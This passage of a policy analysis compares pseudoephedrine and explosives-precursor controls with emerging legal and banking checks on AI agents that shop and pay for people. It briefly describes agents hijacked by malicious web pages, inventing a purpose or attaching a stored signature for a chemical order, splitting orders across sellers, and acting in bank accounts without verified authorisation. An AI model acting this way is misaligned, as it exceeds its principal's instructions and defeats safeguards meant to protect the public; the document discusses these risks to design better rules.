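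Some buyers avoided the prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi by buying pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states. People with Oregon identity documents made more than 30,000 such purchases in about ten months, and people with Mississippi documents made more than 172,000, over periods that varied by state. Many of them presumably wanted to treat a cold without seeing a doctor. But whenever Oregon police could trace pseudoephedrine found in an illegal drug laboratory, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama later changed their laws so that people from Mississippi would need a prescription there too.

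Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no laboratory that had obtained its medicine with a forged or improper prescription. That is a better record than the logbook's, but requiring prescriptions also made the medicine harder for ordinary patients to get. Recorded sales and prescriptions in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. GAO couldn't establish how much of the drop came from laboratories and how much from people who went without, switched to another medicine or bought theirs in Alabama.

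### Production moves elsewhere

Methamphetamine remained easy to find in Oregon after the laboratories had almost disappeared, because traffickers brought it in from Mexico. GAO's *Illicit Synthetic Drugs* (2025) reports that Mexican criminal organisations buy precursors mainly from companies in China, make methamphetamine and fentanyl in Mexico, and smuggle the drugs across the border. They have bought methamphetamine precursors from China and India since at least 2009. Purchase limits at American pharmacies do not affect these orders.

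It isn't clear how much of this trade the American limits caused, since Mexican producers were already dominant when GAO wrote its earlier report. Fentanyl is a clearer case of a rule changing what traffickers bought. Before 2019, Mexican organisations bought finished fentanyl from China. China then placed controls on all fentanyl-related substances, and the organisations began to buy precursors and make the drug themselves. GAO reports that as governments restrict those precursors, Chinese suppliers advertise a growing range of alternatives.

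Europe has the same difficulty with "designer" precursors, which are chemicals created solely to avoid existing controls. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), an evaluation found EU drug-precursor rules deficient, particularly in dealing with these chemicals. A government that lists one chemical at a time usually can't control a substitute until criminals start using it. The United States, Canada and China, among others, have begun to control whole families of related chemicals. The UN's drug commission did so too in March 2024, adding several substances to its list although nobody had yet detected most of them in use. In November 2026, two European Parliament committees voted 85 to four for draft rules that include a ban on designer precursors, The Brussels Times reported.

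### The EU's first explosives law

The EU's first law on explosives precursors applied from September 2014 until 2021. It let each country ban private purchases, license them, or, for three substances, require shops to register each sale. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the proposal for the current law, evaluated how well this had worked.

Restricted products became harder to find in shops. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that sent assessments, said that public access had tangibly decreased. Some manufacturers stopped making these products, and some retailers stopped selling them even where no ban applied. In several countries that issued licences, applications fell after the first year, probably because hobbyists had found substitutes. One country that had faced many attempts to misuse precursors said that its annual police cases involving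 them had fallen by a third.

Much of this evidence is the opinion of officials responsible for enforcing the law. Only 24 of the 273 businesses surveyed for the evaluation replied. Researchers found virtually no restricted products at the large online retailers they checked, although they warned that this sample wasn't representative. Elsewhere, the European Commission concluded that such products, some of them at high strength, were still easy to buy online. Both findings could be true if large retailers had removed the products and smaller sellers hadn't.

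Some attackers obtained restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professional users, a group that the first law didn't define. In one attack, the perpetrator ordered precursors online using different addresses. Sellers only had to report suspicious orders of those chemicals, and it is difficult to spot one when each seller sees a single ordinary order. The 2019 Regulation's checks on business customers address false claims of professional use, but do little about orders spread across sellers.

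Suspicious transaction reports have at least one well-documented success. In 2015, a shop in Germany reported a suspicious purchase of precursors, and the report helped police stop a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt. The suspect had reportedly given a false identity, so an identity check that only recorded the name would have achieved little.

However, reporting varied widely. One country of five million people recorded close to 150 reports of suspicious purchases, losses and thefts in about three and a half years, mostly from the police and other public authorities rather than shops. Market research in one country found that a significant number of retailers didn't know they were selling explosives precursors, which may explain why shops didn't report more.

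The evaluation of the 2019 Regulation should eventually provide better evidence. The European Commission had to complete it by 2 February 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). The Commission held a public consultation between March and June 2025, and in November 2025 it said the evaluation was still under way. It doesn't appear to have published the results since. In its internal security strategy, *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission had planned to propose a revision of the Regulation in 2026.

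### Why rare attacks are hard to count

After the first law took effect, attacks with homemade explosives became more common and killed more people. Those between November 2015 and May 2017 killed at least 195. But terrorist groups also became more capable over the same period, and bomb-making instructions spread online, so the increase doesn't show that the law failed or made matters worse. There might have been more attacks without it.

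A longer comparison would help little unless it covered decades. Suppose Europe suffered an average of four such attacks a year, each independent of the others, and a new rule prevented a quarter of them. The true average would fall to three, but chance alone would often produce two attacks in one year and six in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 55 years of figures before the rule and another 55 after it. Even if the rule prevented half of all attacks, they would need about 12 years on each side, and the threat would have to stay the same throughout.

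Drug laboratories don't present this problem, because with thousands of incidents a year, chance hardly affects the national total. Researchers disagree instead about comparison states and reporting. Rules for AI agents will probably be more like the explosives rules, at least where they aim to prevent a rare disaster. A government may need decades to see whether such a rule reduces the number of disasters, but it can learn much sooner whether companies follow the rule and whether a determined buyer can get round it.

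### Reading a test purchase

The most direct way to check whether precursor rules work is a test purchase, in which an inspector or researcher places an order that the seller ought to refuse or report. At least one EU country does this regularly with explosives precursors, and the European Commission says the purchases showed that fewer restricted products were available. Another country made more than 250 checks on how well shops kept their sales registers, and found violations in over a quarter of the checks.

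Even a perfect result in a small test can be consistent with a failure rate of several percent. Inspectors might ask for a restricted chemical without a licence at 60 randomly chosen shops and be refused at every one. If the true share of shops that would sell is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which is about 55% when *p* is 1% and 4.6% when *p* is 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 5%. When every shop refuses, dividing three by the number of tests approximates this limit, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row.

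Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how many shops a buyer can try. In a country with 2,000 such shops, 100 would sell. Someone who tried shops at random would more likely than not succeed by the fourteenth attempt. Visiting fourteen shops takes a person several days, and they may lose their nerve, but an AI agent could contact fourteen online sellers in minutes.

Reports of failed attempts make this strategy much riskier. If shops report one refusal in ten, the buyer has a 5% chance of getting the chemical at each shop and a 9.5% chance of being refused and reported. A buyer who keeps trying until one of these happens gets the chemical first only about a third of the time. This assumes that police act on a single report and can find the person behind the attempt. If so, the EU's duty to report unsuccessful attempts can add a lot of protection even if shops rarely comply.

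The arithmetic also assumes that the shops are independent and that the test buyers resemble real ones. Testing sixty branches of a chain that all use the same till software is closer to one test than to sixty. An inspector who asks clumsily for a banned product tests whether staff know the list, but not whether they would notice a plausible false story. Both problems could be worse for AI agents. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so an instruction worded to get past one may get past them all.

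Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 companies that make DNA to order, many of which screen both the sequence and the customer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) reports that they placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work, and that 36 of the companies filled them. Although 38 orders would be too few to establish that screening is reliable, 36 failures are enough to show that it was not.

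The result doesn't show how well the customer check works on its own, because the disguise also tested the software that looks for dangerous sequences. A company that didn't recognise the product had little reason to ask why the customer wanted it. Staff at the German shop in the Frankfurt case were better able to ask, because they could see what they were selling.

Investigators sometimes stop before buying anything, which limits what they can conclude. For its 2025 report, GAO had staff pose as buyers and write to Chinese chemical companies whose advertisements offered services such as discreet delivery. GAO didn't confirm through these exchanges that the companies would have supplied the chemicals. Some advertisers may be swindlers with nothing to sell, so counting advertisements is a much less reliable test of supply than completing an order.

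### Which parts did the work

In the United States, the sales limits probably did the most to reduce the number of illegal drug laboratories at first. They made it slow for one person to collect enough medicine for a large batch, and they worked until illegal drug makers recruited more buyers and learned to manage with less medicine. The limits took effect along with rules that put the medicine behind the counter and required identity checks, so no study can cleanly separate the effects of the three measures.

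There is little evidence that identifying buyers works on its own. Limits per person depend on identification, and the records helped police once they had a suspect. But lab incidents more than doubled while every buyer was showing identification and signing a log. For agents, this suggests that naming the principal is worth requiring mainly when another part of the rule uses the name, such as a purchase limit or a register of licence holders.

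Reports from sellers produced the best single success, in Frankfurt, but have the least statistical evidence. The Frankfurt report worked even though the buyer gave a false name, which would have defeated a limit or a logbook. Reporting depends on sellers knowing what they are selling and bothering to report, and the low number of reports from shops suggests that many didn't.

The European licence can't have done much by itself, because hardly anybody applied for one. In the first three and a half years of the original law, the European Commission counted fewer than 1,000 applications across the whole EU and fewer than 500 approvals. Some countries approved 86% of applications and others as few as 1%, so they can't all have been applying the same standard. The ban that the licence exempted people from mattered more. It led shops to stop stocking the restricted products and hobbyists to switch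 to weaker ones, much as Mississippi's prescription rule cut sales of cold medicine by about three quarters. Restricting sales this way causes little hardship when a good substitute exists, as it did for most private uses of strong acids and peroxides, but a lot when ordinary people need the product itself.

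## What the law already requires when an agent does the buying

The law already attributes an AI agent's order to somebody, usually the person who set the agent to work. Sellers of controlled goods must run the same checks whether a customer or a program fills in the form, and banks must know who owns the account used to pay. A new rule would add little by repeating these requirements. It could add duties to establish that the principal asked for a particular purchase, which existing law rarely requires, and to identify buyers of dangerous goods that no precursor law covers.

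### Whose order it is

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that 49 states have enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

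UETA's official commentary says that such a program is a tool and that the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, but they foresaw programs that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to broaden the definition. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracts takes a similar approach, though it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

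If a customer denies having sent an agent to buy acid, the shop has to prove that the order was the customer's act. UETA lets it use any evidence, including how well a security procedure such as a login works. But the shop has to decide whether to ship the acid perhaps months before a court reviews the logs, and UETA doesn't require it to find out anything first.

If a teacher's agent orders far too many chemicals for a school laboratory, the school may still have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a supplier can enforce an order if it reasonably believed that the agent had permission, and if that belief came from something the school did, such as connecting the agent to the school's account. The agent's own claim that it has permission isn't enough. If the school discovers the mistake and keeps the chemicals anyway, it has probably ratified the order, or approved it after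 the fact.

Strictly, these doctrines apply to people and companies, not to software. Stern and Greenwood point out that they may still apply through the deployer. If a company runs a shopping agent for its customers, a court might treat the company as each customer's legal agent, with a duty to act in that customer's best interests. Some deployers already describe themselves this way in their terms of service. Others may prefer to be independent contractors, since a legal agent must meet a very high standard of care.

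UETA also lets some buyers reverse a mistaken order. The provision covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering system. The customer must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. Stern and Greenwood argue that if an agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, the customer can reverse the purchase unless the agent offered a chance to prevent or correct the error, and that no contract can take this right away. That reading looks too generous, because the provision fits poorly when the customer's own agent makes the mistake at a shop that did nothing wrong.

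An older rule of contract law may help more, because it sometimes lets a buyer get out of a contract made by mistake if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A household order for a hundred times the normal amount might give the seller such a reason. If the product were an explosives precursor, the unusual quantity could also require an EU seller to report the order.

### Why controlled goods stay controlled

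UETA can make an agent's order valid as a contract, but the sale must still comply with other applicable laws. The EU's precursor regulation places its duties on whoever supplies the chemical, and has no exception for orders placed by software. A seller that ships strong acid to an unlicensed private buyer breaks the rules even if an agent told it that the buyer had a licence.

On the buyer's side, criminal liability doesn't always follow from the contract. A buyer who exceeds the monthly US limit on pseudoephedrine commits an offence only by doing so "knowingly or intentionally". If an agent looking for cheap cold medicine exceeds that limit across several shops without telling its principal, the principal may owe money for every packet without having committed an offence. A prosecutor would have to show what the principal knew, probably from instructions and messages that only the deployer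 holds.

### An agent with somebody's licence

Suppose a hobbyist in Sweden has a licence for 20% sulphuric acid and keeps scans of the licence and an identity card in cloud storage. An agent with access to that storage finds an online seller, uploads both scans and orders a bottle.

A Swedish authority has checked that the hobbyist is allowed to have the acid, and the seller can check the two documents in the usual way, but neither has checked that the hobbyist asked for the acid. The seller would receive the same files if the agent had misread a passing remark as an instruction, if a flatmate had typed the request on an unlocked laptop, or if a malicious web page had hijacked the agent.

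The documents therefore identify a person who may have had nothing to do with the order. This can also happen with human shoppers, since a flatmate could borrow the scans. But a thief has to find the documents and impersonate the holder, while the agent already has them and has permission to act in the holder's name.

Delivery is a second chance to check the buyer. If the courier checks the photo, the flatmate will fail the check. A hobbyist who never wanted the acid can also refuse the parcel. For a private buyer, this may be the only time anyone checks a living person. Like the check in a shop, it doesn't stop a licence holder from buying for someone else.

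A business purchase needs a human earlier, because only an individual can represent the company. An agent could, however, complete the customer's statement, invent a plausible use for the chemical and attach a stored image of the chemist's signature. EU law on electronic signatures defines a signatory as a natural person, so the form would count as the chemist's declaration only if the chemist had made it. A seller who receives the form can't easily tell whether the chemist did.

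### What a bank knows about an account that an agent uses

US identification rules for banks cover the customer who opens an account, not everyone the customer later allows to use it. Another rule, in force since 2018, requires banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and to monitor it for suspicious transactions. When the customer is a company, the bank must usually also identify a senior manager and anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company. None of these rules specifically requires a bank to find out whether an AI agent is spending the money.

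EU law goes further on paper, requiring a bank to identify any person who purports to act on a customer's behalf and to verify that the customer has authorised them. The bank has to check a bookkeeper who controls a company's account, but may not have to check an AI agent with the same control, because the agent isn't a person. A supervisor could argue that the deployer is the person acting for the customer. The bank would then have to check a well-known company such as Meta or OpenAI, but wouldn't learn from that check what the customer had asked for.

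Banking practice is no further ahead. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026), which covers a banking conference in November, adds that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

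### When a payment counts as authorised

Payment law mainly determines who bears a loss, which depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. The test for authorisation varies with the kind of payment.

| | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | EU payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | Someone else started it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer got no benefit | The customer didn't consent in the form agreed with the bank |
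| Usual limit on the customer's loss | $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card, then $500; possibly more if the customer ignores a statement for 60 days | $50 | €50 for a lost, stolen or misused card or login, with no limit for fraud or gross negligence |
| Effect of handing over the card or login | The other person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them | May create apparent authority | May breach the customer's duty to keep security details safe |

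The last row is the hardest to apply to agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, warns that the federal limit on customers' losses may not apply once they give payment credentials to an agent. Banks have an interest in that reading because they would lose less money under it. The rule refers to giving the card to a "person", and a court might decide that software isn't a person, or might treat the deployer behind it as the person who received the card. A customer whose agent was hijacked has a stronger case, because the customer never gave the card to the attacker.

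EU law also regulates how a customer approves a payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally apply *strong customer authentication* to an online payment. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the approval to the exact amount and the payee. US law has no equivalent requirement for each online payment.

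This suits an agent that asks before every purchase, but not one that spends from a budget, because the customer doesn't know each shop and amount in advance. An agent might be able to use exemptions in the rules, including those for many payments up to €30 and for payees on the customer's trusted list. Otherwise the customer has to approve each payment, or the deployer has to find a legal structure in which the shop collects the money under an earlier agreement. A customer could also give the agent the password and access to the phone, but that would defeat the purpose of requiring both.

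If a customer disputes a payment, an EU bank must show that it authenticated the payment correctly, and a record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed. European law therefore already encourages banks to collect good evidence of consent. But that evidence only covers consent to pay €131 to a particular shop, regardless of what the shop sends. If the principal wants a dangerous product, the payment is authorised and the bank has no dispute to investigate.

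In Britain, when a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money, the firms that send and receive the payment each pay half of the customer's reimbursement, which is capped at £85,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar scheme for agents could expose payment companies to large losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly. It suggests that these companies negotiate contracts to share the risk with agent developers. Such contracts could give deployers a financial reason to keep better records of what customers ask for, even without a new law.

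### Marketplaces must identify sellers, but rarely buyers

Online marketplaces must already identify their sellers. In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers anyone who makes at least 200 sales of new consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, within 12 months. The marketplace must collect and verify these sellers' bank details, tax numbers and contact details, generally within ten days. Sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue on the site must also disclose their name and address to buyers. The marketplace must suspend sellers who don't comply.

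Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has no sales threshold, although it exempts most small marketplaces. Before a business can offer goods or services to consumers on a marketplace, the marketplace must obtain the business's name, contact details, payment account details, any trade register number, and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. The marketplace must use its best efforts to check whether this information is reliable, and must keep it for six months after its relationship with the business ends.

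Lawmakers wrote these rules to stop people from selling stolen, counterfeit or unsafe products anonymously. They had no comparable reason to identify someone buying running shoes, and neither the US nor the EU has a general rule that makes shops do so. The exceptions are for certain products, such as precursors and guns, and for large cash payments. A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report who paid, but an agent buying online will rarely use cash.

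The difference is even more awkward when an agent hires people. Article 30 covers services, unlike the INFORM Act, so a platform where agents hire workers might have to identify a worker who trades as a business. But the article doesn't require the platform to identify the person who wants the errand done.

Seller identification shows that large marketplaces can collect and check identity documents at scale. But there are far more buyers than sellers, and most buyers make only a few purchases a year. A duty to identify every buyer would be expensive and would create records of many harmless purchases. These are good reasons to tie any new duty to particular goods.

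### British guidance and a planned framework

The UK has no specific rules on payments made by AI agents, so firms have to assess them against existing law, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Financial Institutions News reports that four British regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, agree that their existing rules cover AI agents.

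The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, explains what the regulator expects under those regimes. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that financial firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions and what liabilities that could create. If a firm uses its own agents, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for them, even if another company built the software.

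This is close to a know-your-agent check, but it lets each firm choose the method. It may also affect companies that don't think of themselves as financial firms, since an agent that provides payment services or arranges credit may need FCA authorisation, whatever its owner calls itself. The guidance isn't aimed at chemical suppliers or ordinary shops, even when they accept orders from the same agents.

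The FCA is still only planning more specific rules and doesn't appear to have published a draft. In March, it said it would consider whether agent payments required changes to regulation, Payment Expert (2026) reported. In a July review, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, asked the government to examine whether the use of large language models should come under FCA rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). In October, Rusu (2026) set out the regulator's next step in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA intends to develop a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" with companies and policymakers.

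Collecting "goal data" is already under discussion in finance and could matter in other sectors. This data covers what an agent is trying to achieve, for whom, and why. Addleshaw Goddard includes it under data, the first of six building blocks it describes for agentic finance. The aim would be to make agents work well for consumers, and a chemical seller would benefit only if somebody passed the data on.

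### A planned bill and a hearing in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was preparing a bill on AI agents in June 2026. The draft covered the privacy of users' information and whether large technology companies could hinder rival services' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information. A Senate aide said the bill could, for example, protect someone who wanted an outside agent to buy from Facebook Marketplace.

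The bill would therefore have given agents more access to shops, but reports mention no duty on the shops to identify the people behind the agents. A law could require both. A right of access might even make identification more important, since marketplaces could no longer avoid the problem by blocking agents. It isn't clear whether Warner has since introduced the bill, and Congress hasn't enacted it. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

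The House Financial Services Committee discussed identity more directly at a hearing on 2 September. Heath Tarbert of Circle, a company that issues stablecoins, said that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Committee members pressed Circle on the identity controls needed when software starts a transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). The hearing created no obligations, and it also covered stablecoins and digital versions of shares.

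According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, US federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite. US customer identification rules for banks still apply, but US banks have less official guidance than British banks on how to deal with a customer's AI agent.

### What officials said in November

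According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr disclosed in a speech that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation or confirmation that the actions matched customers' instructions. He gave the speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), in Milan on 16 November.

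A Chinese report, 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), describes the agents' actions as unauthorised. That is a stronger claim than saying the bank can't verify an agent's authority, since an unverified agent may still be doing exactly what its customer wants. The coverage gives no count of either kind. The report also lists the safeguards Barr wanted, including explicit consent checks for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

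A second official, in a distant country, spoke on the same day. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) concludes from the two sets of comments that regulators now share two concerns: keeping institutions accountable for agents they deploy, and finding out whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Sharing these concerns does not mean they agree on a rule. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI firms and payment systems could each develop separate protocols, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and has listed consent, disputes and liability among the biggest open issues.

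Three days later, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore set out more concrete plans for safer agents in *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026). Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that the authority will develop a common know-your-agent protocol. Through it, a bank would learn the agent's identity, origin and reliability, which customer it represents, and its authority and mandate. The bank could then decide what to let the agent do, and give it a dedicated secure channel so that customers don't have to share their passwords.

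The protocol would show banks much of what they can't see now. But Chia asked who is responsible if an agent transacts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions, and the announced plans don't settle that. The plans also concern financial institutions, so a seller of restricted chemicals would benefit from the protocol only if the mandate described the goods and the bank or the agent could show it to the seller before the sale.

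## Choosing which purchases to cover

A customer check for AI agents could apply to every purchase, to purchases above a certain price, to a list of dangerous goods, or to worrying patterns across several purchases. Rules on precursor chemicals mostly use lists. A list is probably the best starting point for agents too, but lists go out of date, and they don't cover someone who assembles something dangerous from ordinary products.

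### Four options

Requiring an identity check for every purchase is the simplest rule to write. Nobody has to decide which products are dangerous, and a buyer can't avoid the check by choosing an unlisted substitute or splitting an order. Investigators would have a name for everything an agent bought, but nearly all the names would belong to people buying ordinary things such as food, clothes and phone chargers.

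A price threshold would exempt most small orders. Financial rules often work this way, as with the US duty to report cash payments above $10,000. A threshold makes sense for catching money laundering, where a large payment is itself a reason to look closer. But price is a poor guide to how much harm a product can do. A $200 threshold would cover sofas and plane tickets but miss a cheap bottle of strong acid. It would also cover a lot of ordinary shopping, because the average purchase through Muse is over $200.

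Thresholds also encourage people to split purchases. US law makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 report. An agent can divide an order among ten shops with hardly any extra work for its principal, although someone still has to pay for ten deliveries. When the European Commission considered exempting very small orders of drug precursors, it judged the risk limited because posting one gram of pseudoephedrine would cost far more than the drug itself, but it accepted that the exemption would create a loophole. A threshold based on quantity therefore seems safer than one based on price, at least for goods that are dangerous only in bulk.

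With a list, sellers know which products to check and can ignore the rest. But a list misses new substitutes and usually omits equipment. In a survey for the European Commission's impact assessment, 13 of 28 national authorities called the lack of EU controls on drug-making equipment a major gap. The Commission still rejected such controls as disproportionate. Authorities expected their costs to rise by 35% to 70%, and equipment featured in no more than 1% of the incidents reported to the UN.

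Lists also work less well for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Heroin makers need only about 0.01% of the acetic anhydride that companies legally make and trade, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020). A few careless or corrupt sellers can supply that much even if all the others follow the rules.

The remaining option is to look for patterns across purchases. NPLEx, the American log of cold-medicine sales, does this in its simplest form by adding up one person's purchases of one drug. A more ambitious system would look for combinations of different products. Only this option could catch someone who buys harmless-looking items from separate shops. But somebody would have to hold records from all those shops, including a great deal of innocent shopping, and there would be false alarms.

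Somebody must also decide which combinations matter, and publishing them could help the people the government wants to stop. The EU faces this problem with its voluntary monitoring list, which names chemicals that illegal drug makers use but the law doesn't yet control. The list is confidential and goes only to trusted companies. This keeps it from criminals, but other sellers don't know which chemicals to watch for.

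### What the checks would cost

A fuller check on only the orders for listed goods could cost far less than a quick check on every order. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose agents place a billion orders a year, two million of them for listed goods. A quick identity check on every order, at $0.50 each, would cost $500 million. A fuller check on the listed orders, including a question about purpose, might cost $5 each, or $10 million in total.

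Suppose that 20 of the listed orders come from people who mean harm, and the fuller check stops half of them. The check would then cost $1 million per dangerous order stopped. To match that rate, the check on every order would have to stop 500 dangerous orders. That is possible only if many dangerous purchases involve unlisted goods, and nobody has a reliable count of those.

This comparison slightly overstates the cost of the broad rule, because a company doesn't need to verify a customer again for every order. Meta could check each of Muse's 11 million account holders once. At $5 each, that would cost $55 million, and afterwards only new customers would need a check. A customer's purpose, however, can change with every order. A government could therefore require deployers to identify all their customers once, and require sellers to ask about purpose only for listed goods.

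In the EU, about 3,500 companies must check the purpose of certain drug precursor purchases by obtaining a signed declaration of intended use from the customer. The European Commission estimates that this costs them €22.5 million a year, or about €6,400 each. It expects an electronic check to save €17.6 million of that, leaving about €1,400 each. The electronic check may well be better as well as cheaper, since companies described the paper declaration as prone to errors and easy to falsify.

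### Should agents face stricter rules than people?

One argument for stricter rules is that an agent can quickly and easily try one seller after another. The EU's 24-hour deadline for reporting suspicious orders is reasonable when a buyer has to travel between shops, but an agent could place all its orders before anyone had read the first report. Sellers also don't meet the buyer, so nobody notices if the customer can't explain what the chemical is for.

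Anyone who shops online buys without meeting the seller, so the lack of a meeting supports stricter rules for remote sales in general, such as the lower US limit on pseudoephedrine bought by mail order. Agents' ability to order repeatedly and quickly is a better reason to single them out, but it would justify a cap on the number of orders or a waiting period before dispatch more than stricter identity checks.

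One argument for treating agents and people equally is that a litre of strong acid is just as dangerous whichever of them orders it. Stricter rules for agents also work only when the seller knows that the customer is using one, and an agent that pays with a one-time card fills in the same checkout form as a person. If declared agents faced extra fees and a day's delay, some deployers would disguise theirs as human shoppers, and anyone planning harm would want to. Sellers would then look most closely at the deployers who had been honest. A buyer could also avoid the rule by letting the agent find the product and then placing the order personally.

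Holding agents to the same rules as human customers also has a weakness, because many of those rules depend on people being slow. A limit of one bottle per order does little if an agent can place fifty orders.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still deal with most of this. Suppose sellers had to ask every remote buyer of a listed product to confirm the order personally, for example with a fingerprint on their phone. This would be easy for a human shopper, who is already at the screen, but an agent would have to get its principal to do it. Limits could also apply to each principal's purchases across all shops, whether the principal or an agent placed the orders. Under these rules, an agent would gain nothing by posing as a person, because people and agents would be treated the same.

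### Three test orders

The table applies each option to a $250 weekly grocery order, a $30 restricted chemical, and eight ordinary products, each bought for $20 from a different shop, that are dangerous when combined. The price threshold is $200.

| Rule | Groceries | Restricted chemical | Eight items from eight shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | Checked needlessly | Checked | Eight checks, none of which shows anything wrong |
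| Above $200 | Checked needlessly | Missed | Missed |
| Listed goods | Not checked | Checked | Missed |
| Patterns | Recorded, and probably ignored | Checked if it fits a pattern | Possibly caught, if one company has all eight records |

For groceries, it is hard to defend stricter rules for agents than for people. An agent's speed doesn't matter when it is buying milk, and some customers will use one because they find it difficult to shop themselves. Even a list of covered goods needs care, because a grocery order might include nail-polish remover containing acetone. Drug makers also use acetone, but they need tens of litres to make a kilogram of their product, so a minimum quantity would exempt a single bottle.

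The restricted chemical is the best case for treating agents and people equally. The seller should ask for the same licence or business details whether a person or an agent fills in the form. An agent's ability to try many sellers adds a risk, but the EU's duty to report failed attempts already targets this risk and would work for agents if the reports arrived quickly enough.

Agents make the biggest difference with the eight separate items. A person would have to work out which products to buy, find the shops and place each order, while an agent could do all of it from one instruction. But stricter identity checks would achieve almost nothing, because each shop would receive a small, ordinary order from a customer with a genuine name. The deployer might be the only company able to tell that the eight orders belonged to one task, and it would lose that ability if the principal used several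 agents or bought half of the items by hand.

### How lists fall behind

The EU's experience with drug precursors shows how long it can take to add something to a list. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), from the European Parliament's research service, links the current system's difficulties to listing substances individually while drug markets change.

On 18 September 2026, EU controls took effect on nine more chemicals. Eight are ingredients for synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulant drugs, and the ninth is for amphetamine, according to the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026). Police and customs had been seizing growing amounts of these chemicals for some years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 9.2.2026* (2026) shows that government experts discussed the proposal in detail in early April 2025. The Commission adopted it ten months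 later, and it appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 April 2026. The controls took effect more than 17 months after the experts' meeting.

Some of the delay was justified. Drug companies use one of the nine chemicals to make a muscle relaxant, and two others to make bupropion, which treats depression and helps people stop smoking. Those companies and their suppliers needed time to get licences and secure their premises, so the Commission gave them four months. Applying the controls immediately could have interrupted the supply of medicines.

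Seventeen months is roughly in line with earlier experience. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation found that listing a substance took 12 to 15 months, and that drug makers could often develop a replacement sooner. Amphetamine producers in the EU used the chemical BMK until about 2010. As controls on it took hold, they moved to a substitute, APAAN, which the EU listed in late 2013. Seizures of APAAN then fell sharply. But by 2018 producers had a new substitute, and they had started using another before the EU listed both in 2020.

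Listing a chemical quickly seems to help. Two ingredients for MDMA, or ecstasy, first turned up in 2013, but the EU didn't list them until late 2020. Seizures had reached about eight tonnes a year by then, and fell to 51 kilograms in 2023. Another MDMA ingredient first appeared in 2021, and the EU listed it in 2022, before traffickers had time to build a large trade. Seizures of it fell by about 90% in two years.

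These falls don't show that fewer ingredients were available overall. Total seizures of designer precursors rose from 41 tonnes in 2022 to 131 tonnes in 2023. They made up about 90% of the main drug ingredients that authorities seized that year. Listing a chemical may suppress it while producers switch to others. Seizures also depend on how hard authorities look, so the totals are only a rough guide to the trade.

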